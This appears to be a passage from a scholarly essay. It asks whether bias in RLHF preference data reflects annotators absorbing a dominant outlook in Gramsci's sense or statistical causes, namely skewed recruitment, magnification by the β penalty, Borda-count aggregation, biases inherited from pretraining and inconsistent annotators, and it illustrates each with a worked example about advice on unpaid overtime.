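Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who label harmful content, with less about people who compare answers. They propose that prolonged stress may shift what annotators prefer. Suppose rested annotators divide evenly between two answers about grief, while exhausted ones choose the more soothing answer 70 per cent of the time. If half the ratings come from exhausted people, the dataset will show a 60 per cent preference for the soothing answer, and hiring more people on the same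 shifts will not remove this skew. This is a hypothesis, and they do not claim to have found the effect in any company's data. Still, annotators may give the same answer because they share working conditions, even if they do not share an outlook and are not obeying an instruction.

### Workers who found the labels obvious

The best evidence for consent comes from an earlier study, *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, for which Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two image-labeling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Bulgaria. The annotators mostly did not feel that clients were imposing anything on them. They called the labels self-evident and the work straightforward.

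Almost all the Bulgarian company's workers were refugees from the Middle East. One client had them sort photographs of faces by sex, age and ethnicity, using a list that included Caucasian, Chinese, Latino and "Afroamerican" but had no obvious category for Arabs. Ali, who managed the project, said it was the one job nobody had asked him about. When the interviewer asked how he could tell whether a woman was over 65, he zoomed in on her face and said, "Everything is clear!" He may have accepted the categories, or he may have seen no reason to criticise a customer's list in front of a visitor. An intern at the company suggested that language was part of the problem, because staff and workers lacked a shared vocabulary for discussing race and gender.

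Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, recalled a project in which she had been entirely sure of her interpretation until the client corrected her. She concluded that "I had been wrong all along." She changed her mind, rather than just giving in, because she thought the client knew better, which is close to what Gramsci meant by prestige. Still, a client does know best which categories its product needs, and a worker can defer to it on that point without adopting its view of society.

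The Argentine workers that Miceli and Posada interviewed had more than wages to lose. Their company recruited from the slums around Buenos Aires and preferred candidates who were unlikely to find work elsewhere. It paid the legal minimum, about $1.70 an hour in 2019, but as a regular salary, and workers had won permanent contracts by organising. Nati, who had risen from annotator to analyst, said, "Now I have a desk, a future, and I feel appreciated." Gramsci's account fits this company much better than it fits the Venezuelan platforms. The employer made real concessions while keeping control of the work, and some workers became loyal to it. We can't infer from their loyalty that they agreed with the content of the labels.

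### What a label records under contract

Whether an annotator's agreement with the content matters depends on the annotator's role. In the overtime example, annotators in Coyne's three roles would answer different questions. An annotator who extends the developer's judgment has to say which answer best fits the company's policy. One who gives evidence may have to say whether an answer is accurate about employment law, or whether most people would find it helpful. One who exercises authority speaks for the public and helps decide how a chatbot should respond to such questions. Coyne thinks no annotator has this authority alone, but a random or representative group might, provided the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

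Each role calls for different checks. When annotators extend the developer's judgment, it makes sense to test them on items the developer has already answered and to measure how often they agree. Agreement scores also suit questions of fact. They are unsuitable when the developer wants to know what a community thinks, because disagreement is then part of the finding, or when annotators have authority. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, since its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence. He warns that a company may advertise its annotators as independent voices while controlling their answers, which would let it shift responsibility for the result onto them.

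When annotators extend the developer's judgment, a label is correct if it matches what the developer would have said. The developer hires people who can produce that match, tells them how, tests them on it and may dismiss them if they fail. This is enough to explain the label without the annotators' consent. An annotator who privately thinks the advice about overtime is weak will record the same preference as one who thinks it wise, provided both are competent and want to keep the job. Hegemony among annotators can therefore explain only the judgments they make where the instructions give no guidance.

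There are two objections to this. The first is that hegemony may explain why people follow such instructions so readily. Some of the annotators in Miceli, Schuessler and Yang's study believed that whoever pays has the right to decide what the data mean, a belief about work and property that clearly benefits whoever pays. This is a fair point about the employer's authority, but the same belief would lead annotators to favour the union if a union were paying. The second objection is that the people who wrote the instructions also had an outlook, which they may have absorbed in the way Gramsci describes. That would be hegemony among developers, and the annotators' labels would be poor evidence for it when the guidelines themselves are available.

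Even when guidelines leave a question open, annotators may not answer it with their own judgement. In Buenos Aires, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang watched a team classify vehicles at a petrol station for a large company that had deliberately left the categories open. The company was trying out several suppliers and planned to hire the best. The annotators worried about whether a sports utility vehicle was a car, but they worried more about what the client expected, and they tried to guess it. Nati described the method as "trying to put ourselves in their shoes". Annotators' own outlook can reach the data only if the guidelines leave room for it, but leaving room isn't enough to ensure that it does.

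### Scott's objection

James Scott spent about two years, from 1978, in a Malaysian rice-growing village that he called Sedaka and described in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). Poor villagers were polite to the landowners who employed them, but among themselves they called them stingy and dishonest, and some of them stole rice or worked slowly. When landowners began hiring combine harvesters, which took away harvest work, groups of women tried to avoid planting for the farmers who used the machines, without announcing a boycott. Somebody who had listened only to conversations between rich and poor would have concluded that the poor accepted their position. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott called what people say in front of the powerful the "public transcript" and what they say elsewhere the "hidden transcript". He thought that Gramscians had often mistaken the public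 transcript for consent.

In this sense, a paid rating is about as public as a statement can be. The annotator knows that the client will read it, may score it, and can withhold money because of it. The workers' guides to matching the majority look like part of a hidden transcript, since they record how to satisfy the system rather than what anyone believes. Satisfaction surveys and interviews at the workplace have the same problem, although OpenAI's survey was at least anonymous.

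Scott allowed that domination might shape people's private beliefs under rare conditions. One was that the subordinates could expect to hold power themselves eventually. Another was that they were isolated from one another and closely watched, with nowhere to talk freely. Annotators who work alone at home, on software that times and scores them, come close to meeting the second condition. The Venezuelans had Facebook and WhatsApp groups, but Miceli and Posada found their interviewees through such groups, so we don't know how many workers had nobody to complain to.

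This objection has a limit, however, because people need a reason to make the effort of performing agreement. Annotators can hardly be hiding their true opinions about which of two recipes is clearer, and on many questions they don't know what the client would like to hear. If we treated every sign of agreement as a performance, no evidence could count in favour of consent. Scott did not argue that way. He listened to what people said when the landlord was absent, and the equivalent for annotators is to collect ratings that nobody can trace to them.

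### One pair of answers, judged three ways

Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the effect of different instructions on the data needed more study, and Coyne was still asking for such research in 2026. A simple experiment would help a lot. It would use the two answers about unpaid overtime and randomly divide 300 annotators from one pool into three groups of 100.

The first group works under detailed guidelines, which include the rule "prefer advice that resolves workplace problems informally". The second has no guidelines and chooses the better answer. Annotators in both groups use their normal accounts, and the client reviews their ratings before paying. The third group has no guidelines either, but the client pays its members in advance and cannot link a rating to a person. The table gives invented figures for the share of each group that prefers the quiet word with the manager.

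| What the annotators are doing | Detailed guidelines | No guidelines, client reviews | No guidelines, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with the instructions | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Complying with what they think the client wants | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Consenting | 90% | 85% | 85% |

The first column is the same in every row, so we cannot tell from ratings made under detailed guidelines which of these is happening. A developer could confirm this by giving a fourth group the opposite rule. If 90 per cent of that group then favoured the union, the ratings would be changing with the rule.

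If the majority disappears when the guidelines are removed, annotators were following instructions. If it survives without guidelines but disappears when annotators are anonymous, they were performing for the client, as Scott would expect. If it survives both changes, they accept the view, at least passively. That would support the hegemony account without proving it, because a view can be popular without any dominant group having spread it. Real results would probably be mixed. If 70 per cent of the anonymous group preferred the quiet word, against 85 per cent of the group under review, we could attribute about 15 points of the majority to performance.

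Annotators who are anonymous and have already been paid may stop reading and click at random. This pulls every result towards 50 per cent, which can be mistaken for evidence of compliance. If 85 per cent of a group honestly preferred the quiet word but four in ten clicked at random, the recorded figure would be 71 per cent. Including some pairs in which one answer is gibberish makes it possible to estimate how much clicking is random. If 98 per cent of choices on those pairs are right, about 4 per cent of clicks are random, and carelessness cannot account for a large fall. With a hundred people in each group, a fall from 85 to 50 per cent is far larger than chance would produce, but a fall from 85 to 78 could easily be due to chance.

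Annotators may also not believe the promise. Someone like Juan, who lost an account without explanation, has good reason to suspect that the client can still identify him. Survey researchers address this problem with a method called randomised response. Each annotator tosses a coin in private, chooses the union answer on heads whatever they think, and answers honestly on tails. Nobody can then hold a vote for the union against an annotator, because the coin may have decided it, but the honest split in the whole pool is still easy to work out. If half the pool prefers the union, about 75 per cent of the answers will favour it. If only 15 per cent do, about 57.5 per cent of the answers will. However, the coin decides half the answers, so the developer has to pay for many more of them.

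## How a narrow pool's preferences become the model's behaviour

A model can give one-sided advice about unpaid overtime even if its annotators were sincere and no dominant group had shaped their views. The developer may have recruited people who happen to prefer raising the matter privately with a manager. The training method may have turned a modest majority preference into advice the model gives almost every time. Or the text the model learned from may have given it that slant before any annotator judged its answers. Together, these causes are the main rival to a Gramscian explanation. None of them requires a theory of power, so if they account for the whole slant, the concept of hegemony adds nothing to the explanation.

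### How training magnifies a majority

In the last step of RLHF, the model learns to produce high-scoring answers but pays a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the work that introduced DPO, set out the mathematics. Training looks for the model with the highest value of average reward minus β times the drift, where drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The developer chooses β, a positive number. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one lets the reward dominate. The best possible model then follows this formula:

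P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

P₀ is the probability that the starting model, called the reference model, gives the answer, and r is the reward model's score for that answer. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the probabilities, we calculate the right-hand side for every possible answer and scale the results to add up to one.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to recommend the quiet word (Answer A) or the union (Answer B). In the population 45 per cent of people prefer A, but in the annotator pool 70 per cent do. If the reward model fits the pool exactly under the Bradley–Terry formula, A leads by 0.85 points, and exp(0.85) is 7/3, the same as the odds in the pool. With only two answers, the tuning formula therefore simplifies:

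odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × (odds of A in the pool)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the odds after tuning are 7 to 3, and the model gives A 70 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. The odds become (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784 to 1, so the model gives A about 99.98 per cent of the time. Users would see the union answer, which three in ten annotators preferred, in about one in 4,800 conversations.

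Now suppose the developer recruits a representative pool, in which 45 per cent prefer A. The union answer wins, as it should. With β = 1 the model gives A 45 per cent of the time, but with β = 0.1 it gives A only about 12 per cent. Fair recruitment changes which side wins, but it does not guarantee fair treatment of the side that loses. A developer could also treat the losing side fairly without having recruited fairly.

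The second problem is worst when there is no penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a pool that splits 51 to 49. A model that only maximises reward would always give the answer the 51 prefer.

This magnification is often what a developer wants. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which developers don't want a model to repeat in half of its answers. But the formula treats a 70 per cent majority on a question of fact exactly like a 70 per cent majority on how to deal with an employer. The 99.98 per cent figure is a limit, which the model may not reach if developers stop training early.

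In this example, recruitment accounts for the 25-point gap between the population and the pool, and the choice of β accounts for most of the rest. Neither explains why 45 per cent of the population prefers the quiet word. Gramsci's theory is about that preference, which would still need explaining even if the statistical account of the model's slant were entirely correct.

### Who was recruited

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on ratings from different groups to find out how much recruitment matters. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to prompts about gender. ParticipantsScored each response on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

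Men rated the responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating rather than differences in the scores themselves.

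Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models tuned on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than models tuned on men's. Answers were more emotionally aware after tuning on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', and on White participants' ratings rather than Black participants'. Each difference was 3 to 5 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85 per cent of the time.

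This is good evidence that the same method, applied to different people's judgments, produces different models. The effects are modest, however, and people within each group often disagreed. On a measure of agreement where 0 means chance and 1 means unanimity, toxicity ratings within each group scored between 0.33 and 0.44, so a pool of liberals doesn't supply a single liberal view. The study did not include a question about unions, which might divide liberals and conservatives more sharply than these prompts did.

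Earlier research looked at finished models, most of which are now obsolete. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The models tuned on human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans than the untuned ones. One tuned model, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent.

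The highly educated pools that Chalkidis documented do not seem to explain this. Most of the OpenAI labellers who answered the InstructGPT survey were not American, let alone wealthy Americans. And no plausible pool would be 99 per cent in favour of any president, so that figure looks more like the result of magnifying a pool's preferences than of who was recruited.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared versions of the Llama 2 and Mistral models from before and after each stage of training. On a word-guessing task, the untuned models did about equally well with transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Tuning improved performance on all three but widened the gap between them from about 1 per cent to as much as 17.1 per cent. It also increased the models' agreement with American opinions relative to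 their agreement with opinions from Jordan, China and Nigeria.

Most of the gap between kinds of English appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers and before it learns from any comparisons. GPT-4 made the comparisons for three of the four finished chatbots, so a narrow pool of human annotators could not have caused those three models' opinion results, although a reader who saw only the results might have blamed one.

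It is also hard to tell how far a reward model's biases come from the people who supplied its preference data. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to favour a particular group was not enough to correct this. The poor match may come from the pool of annotators, from how training combined their judgments, or from the underlying model.

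### How disagreement is averaged

When annotators compare more than two answers, the method of combining their judgments can change which answer wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's training data, such as the annotator's identity.

They proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is, in effect, the average share of people who prefer it to each of its rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

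Suppose a third answer about overtime, C, recommends keeping a written record of the extra hours. Of 100 annotators, 51 rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to each rival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: quiet word | 51% against B, 51% against C | 51% |
| B: union | 49% against A, 100% against C | 74.5% |
| C: written record | 49% against A, 0% against B | 24.5% |

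The quiet word beats both rivals head to head, but the union answer has the highest average win rate and therefore the highest score. The Bradley–Terry formula, fitted to these comparisons, puts the union answer (B) about 0.7 points ahead of the quiet word (A). With β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give each answer, the trained model would recommend the union about 99.9 per cent of the time, although most annotators prefer the quiet word.

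B wins because of C. If the developer had left out the written record, A would have won. The choice of candidate answers, in which annotators usually have no say, can therefore decide the outcome even when every annotator judges sincerely. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this kind of result among the known failures of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. The survey also notes that the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an enormous range of answers and changes as developers collect more data.

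The Borda count also gives little weight to how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. A reward model trained on the users' feedback would give information about the grant a low score. This would spare most users a slight annoyance, but some of the poorer students might never learn how they could afford college.

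A developer can't fix this with a better formula, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always work out the average benefit of an answer from comparisons alone. Asking people how strongly they feel would help, but a model that gave great weight to strong feelings could end up serving fanatics.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 51 who favour the quiet word pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would become 51 per cent for A, 50 for C and 49 for B, and A would win. But this takes coordination and some knowledge of how training works. A more obvious reason for a paid annotator to misreport is to match the majority and avoid a ban.

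The hidden context can include the instruction an annotator was following as well as people's identities. Anthropic's 2022 dataset mixes comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in about 4 per cent of cases, the one trained on helpfulness in 52 per cent, and the one trained on both in 25 per cent.

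Ali and colleagues tested several ways of handling disagreement among raters before training. An average of three people had rated each response, and their ratings differed about 85 per cent of the time. The table shows how much each method reduced the toxicity of the tuned models' answers compared with untuned models.

| How the ratings were combined | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
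| Average them | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Replacing a majority vote with the full set of ratings changed the outcome by 0.084, more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. For this outcome, how the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than the raters' sex.

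Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The second claim is true by definition, but their results give less support to the first. Averaging also hides who disagreed, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The unanimous set did worst, but only about one response in seven could have qualified for it, so those models had much less training data. The benefit may have come from preserving more detail, including how strongly people felt. Consistent with this, five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, while the same ratings converted to "agree" or "disagree" reduced it by only 0.198.

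### What the model inherited

Real models rarely start out equally likely to give either of two answers, though assuming so simplifies the arithmetic. When Xiao and colleagues generated random pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B, they found that the model was often nearly certain to favour one. They suspect this is partly because longer answers are less probable. Suppose that web text has left our model recommending the quiet word 90 per cent of the time. The next table uses the tuning formula to show how often it would do so after training.

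| Who judges | Even start, β = 1 | Even start, β = 0.1 | 90% start, β = 1 | 90% start, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow pool, 70% prefer A | 70% | 99.98% | 95% | 99.998% |
| Representative pool, 45% prefer A | 45% | 12% | 88% | 55% |

If the model starts out recommending the quiet word 90 per cent of the time, it still recommends it most of the time after training, even though a representative pool prefers the union. An outsider who studied only the finished model could easily conclude that the annotators were biased towards managers. Lowering β weakens the inherited bias, from 88 to 55 per cent, but also magnifies any majority preference among the annotators. Xiao and colleagues point out that the inherited bias would remain even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly.

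Reward models don't represent the pool's preferences perfectly, partly because developers build them from language models, whose biases they inherit. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They recorded the score each model gave to every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the 54 versions of the question were positive, and half were negative, for instance about the worst thing ever. On the positive versions, models based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and models based on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed on the negative versions, as one would expect if the models have different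 value biases. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the highest-scoring word for the greatest thing ever was "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the underlying language models, including versions that had only been pre-trained. They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many.

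Some early annotation projects collected fewer than 100,000 comparisons, which may not have been enough to remove an inherited lean of this kind. This inference is rough, because Christian and colleagues trained small models and mainly tested single words. It is unknown whether a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" would affect advice about overtime. But they held the annotators' judgments constant and the models still ended up with different values, which neither recruitment nor hegemony among annotators can explain.

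The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning also shape the model's behaviour. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 contested questions on 11 topics during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. After learning to imitate answers from real conversations with GPT-3.5, one Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral about immigration, and most of the change came in the first tenth of that training. When the researchers trained the same model on different examples, it instead became 15 points more likely to be supportive.

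Preference tuning usually changed less. Bhatia and colleagues trace this to the standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers tend to take almost the same stance, so choosing between them teaches a model little about values. They describe the resulting shifts as minimal, which seems too strong, since one tuning method made supportive answers on climate change 27 points more likely. When they built pairs that differed clearly in values, preference tuning did reshape the model. An annotator's outlook can therefore influence the model most when the two answers differ in outlook, as when one suggests a quiet word with a manager and the other suggests forming a union.

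A reward model may not learn even an annotator's clear choice. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tested an open reward model on the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's dataset, which had been part of its training data. In 26 per cent of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer that the human had rejected. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the pairs. It agreed with the humans on 86 per cent of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34 per cent of those where the reward model had disagreed both times. The two models may have learned a shared idea of helpfulness from similar text, or the human labels may have been poor in those cases. Revel and colleagues find signs of both. This reward model reflected its annotators' views imperfectly, so we can't infer a pool's outlook directly from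 the scores.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

All these calculations assume that "70 per cent prefer A" reflects preferences people really hold. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether this is always true. It draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when the same Americans answered the same political questions at different times, their earlier answers on several issues did little to predict their later ones. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway.

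Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two datasets where it could be checked. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses out of 100, some annotators scored identical or nearly identical exchanges more than once. In about 20 per cent of these repeats, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

*PluriHarms* (Li et al., 2026) introduced the second dataset, which records how harmful people consider various requests to a chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings that each of 100 annotators gave to requests with similar meanings, and in about 36 per cent of pairs the ratings differed by 15 points or more. Some of these requests did differ in harmfulness, but one annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in other words.

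Ghafouri and colleagues found that such errors did not cancel out the way random errors mostly would in a large pool. The less consistent half of the annotators rated content 13.19 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of the requests.

The rating scale may explain some of this. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a strict rater will look more reliable than a lenient one who thinks just as carefully. If so, filtering for consistency would partly select for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained reward model, and the 18.6 per cent figure describes labels, not a chatbot's behaviour. Still, a developer could considerably change a dataset's standard of harm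 through what looks like routine quality control.

Better recruitment would not solve this. Li et al. found that education and past experience of toxic content help explain why annotators disagree with one another. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in individual annotators' own labels. The choice of judge still matters when the judges are AI models. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that each pair of AI annotators it compared gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20 per cent of the samples.

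Unstable answers are a problem for a Gramscian as well as for a statistician, because it is hard to say that annotators have accepted a dominant group's outlook if rewording the question changes what they think. But such answers are compatible with Gramsci's theory, because he thought that most people's view of the world was a jumble and that a dominant group could still govern through it.

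## Common sense, and what it predicts about annotators' judgments

Gramsci called the jumble of beliefs that most people live by *senso comune*, usually translated as "common sense". *'A matter of commonsense'*, a history of the 1957 polio epidemic in Coventry, summarises the anthropologist Kate Crehan's view that English speakers generally use the phrase as praise. The Italian phrase is more neutral and covers whatever most people supposedly believe, including superstitions. Gramsci could therefore call a belief common sense and still ask where people had got it. If annotators got their common sense from a dominant group, preference data should show patterns that unrepresentative recruitment would not produce.

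### Two outlooks in one person

*The Study of Philosophy and of Historical Materialism* (Gramsci, 1932), from the eleventh of his prison notebooks, begins by claiming that everyone is a philosopher. Everyone has a view of the world, because their language, religion and everyday opinions contain one. Most people never chose this view but absorbed it from their village, their parish or the people they work with, so it mixes "elements of the cave-man" with modern science, and the parts need not fit together. There is more than one common sense, because each is the product of a particular time and place.

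Common sense is the uncritical and inconsistent stock of beliefs that people take for granted. Good sense is the sound, practical part of it. Gramsci's example is the popular saying that one should take things philosophically. He found in it some encouragement to be resigned and patient, but also advice to think before acting. He called the second part the "sound nucleus of common sense" and thought that people could develop it into something coherent. An employee who says "don't make a fuss until you know the facts" may be expressing both resignation and good sense.

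Gramsci thought hypocrisy might explain why a few individuals profess one view and act on another, but not why large masses of people do. He attributed the mass case to what he called contradictory consciousness. A subordinate group, he argued, has its own undeveloped outlook, which shows only occasionally, when the group acts together. In normal times the group follows somebody else's lead. It has "borrowed from another group a conception which is not its own", and it affirms this conception in words and comes to believe it.

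Suppose Carla, who works an unpaid hour because she thinks a decent employee helps the firm through a hard year, also covers for a colleague who slips out at five and would think badly of anyone who reported him. She has one view of what employees owe the firm and another of what they owe each other, and she may never have compared them. Gramsci thought that a borrowed view, like hers of what employees owe the firm, influences how people behave and can leave them so divided that they do nothing.

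The theory is easy to abuse, because it lets an observer decide which of Carla's views is really hers. Gramsci favoured the view implicit in what people do. But pressure can affect what people do as well as what they say. Anna stays late only because she fears for her job, so her conduct reveals little about what she believes.

### What a quick comparison records

An annotator who compares two answers about unpaid overtime reads two short texts, usually alone, and her own group has nothing at stake. Gramsci would expect the borrowed outlook to prevail here, because she is judging texts rather than refusing to work the hour or joining a union. She has no colleagues to act with and little time to examine why one answer seems more sensible.

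On the other hand, the question is concrete, and the surveys Mann reviewed suggest that prevailing values appeal less to workers when a question concerns their own lives. An annotator who has worked unpaid hours may well judge the answers from that experience. Comparing answers is therefore somewhere between stating a principle and acting, and probably closer to stating a principle, especially on subjects the annotator knows only by hearsay.

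If so, preference data will tend to understate whatever outlook is implicit in how subordinate groups act. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would measure the borrowed outlook more precisely but would not reveal the implicit one.

### How widely people share the obvious

Two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, measured common sense directly in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, a summary by their own laboratory, explains that they collected 4,407 claims and recruited 2,046 people, each of whom judged 50 of the claims at random. Participants said whether they agreed with a claim and whether they thought most others would. Liu (2024), in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of reading-group slides, sets out the two formulas:

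consensus = 2 × |share who agree − ½|

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) give an example from the same data in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. Of 22 people who judged the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 expected most others to agree, so consensus is 73 per cent, awareness 95 per cent and commonsensicality 83 per cent. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which gives a consensus of 14 per cent.

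People agreed most about plainly worded facts and least about abstract claims. According to *Common sense is not actually very common*, a press account, about 44 per cent of the claims were common sense to at least three-quarters of respondents, and only 6.6 per cent were common sense to everyone. But unanimity is a strict standard. An average of 23 people judged each claim, and all 23 would accept a belief that 95 per cent of the population holds less than a third of the time.

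Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who agreed on many claims at once. Liu reports that in a sample of 50 claims, only about 8 per cent of people shared the same view on as many as a quarter of them. Whiting and Watts estimated most of the answers with a statistical model, because nobody had judged more than a small fraction of the full set of claims. Liu notes that the model probably exaggerated agreement.

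This is weaker evidence against a dominant outlook than it seems. If 80 per cent of people held each of twelve unrelated beliefs, only about 7 per cent would hold all twelve. An outlook can therefore have a large majority on every question even though hardly anyone holds the complete set. Gramsci thought ordinary outlooks were disjointed, so he would have expected something like this.

Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that age, education and political leaning made no significant difference to a person's level of common sense. This could mean that the same outlook had reached everybody, which would support Gramsci, but the score measures only how often a person agrees with the majority. If managers and workers each matched the majority on 80 claims out of 100 but departed from it on different ones, they would disagree with each other on as many as 40.

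Nguyen and colleagues split the 2,046 people into random halves and compared how commonsensical each half found each claim. The correlation was only 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of that shortfall is due to chance, because only about a dozen people in each half judged any one claim. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked people in five regions of India 515 questions about everyday life and found that answers matched across all five regions for only 39.4 per cent of the questions. Even ordinary customs may be less widely shared within a country than its people suppose.

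People also misjudge what others believe. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* reports that participants systematically overestimated how many others shared religious beliefs, while their guesses about technical subjects were almost exactly right on average. A belief can seem more widely held than it is, so annotators who try to match the majority may defer to a majority that does not exist.

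### Four predictions

Suppose a narrow pool of annotators prefers the advice to have a quiet word with the manager. If sampling bias is the only problem, the annotators judged by their own standards but were the wrong people to ask, and the developer can fix this by asking others. If the advice belongs to an outlook that subordinate groups have adopted, asking others will help less. The two explanations lead to different predictions on four points.

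| | A dominant outlook has spread | The pool is merely unrepresentative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Widening the pool | Changes the data less than the groups' different interests would suggest | Changes the data by as much as the groups differ |
| 2. Agreement between groups | Highest where the outlook goes unnoticed, lower where people openly contest an issue | Depends on who is in the pool, whether or not anyone contests the issue |
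| 3. Principles and concrete choices | Diverge in a consistent direction, most among subordinate groups | Diverge only through carelessness or chance |
| 4. Organised discussion | Shifts subordinate groups' judgments more than further sampling does | Has no special effect, while better sampling corrects the data |

Testing these predictions requires data that record who made each judgment, and Anthropic's published comparisons do not. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, notes that few datasets link people's profiles and stated preferences to their judgments, and uses the best known of those that do, PRISM. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected PRISM from 1,500 people at the end of 2023 and describe it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Each participant described their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held about six conversations on subjects they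 chose. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered, and the participant scored the answers and continued with the highest-scoring model.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, created a larger dataset called Community Alignment, in which people chose the best of four answers and often explained why. Two other datasets record judgments about single texts instead of comparisons. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had people judge whether chatbot conversations were safe, and Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, had people rate how offensive they found social media comments. The DICES figures below come from the smaller and more balanced of its two parts.

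| Dataset | People | Material | People judging each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, from 75 countries | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603, from 5 countries | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| DICES | 104, from the United States | 350 conversations | 104 |
| D3CODE | 4,309, from 21 countries | 4,554 comments | At least 24 |

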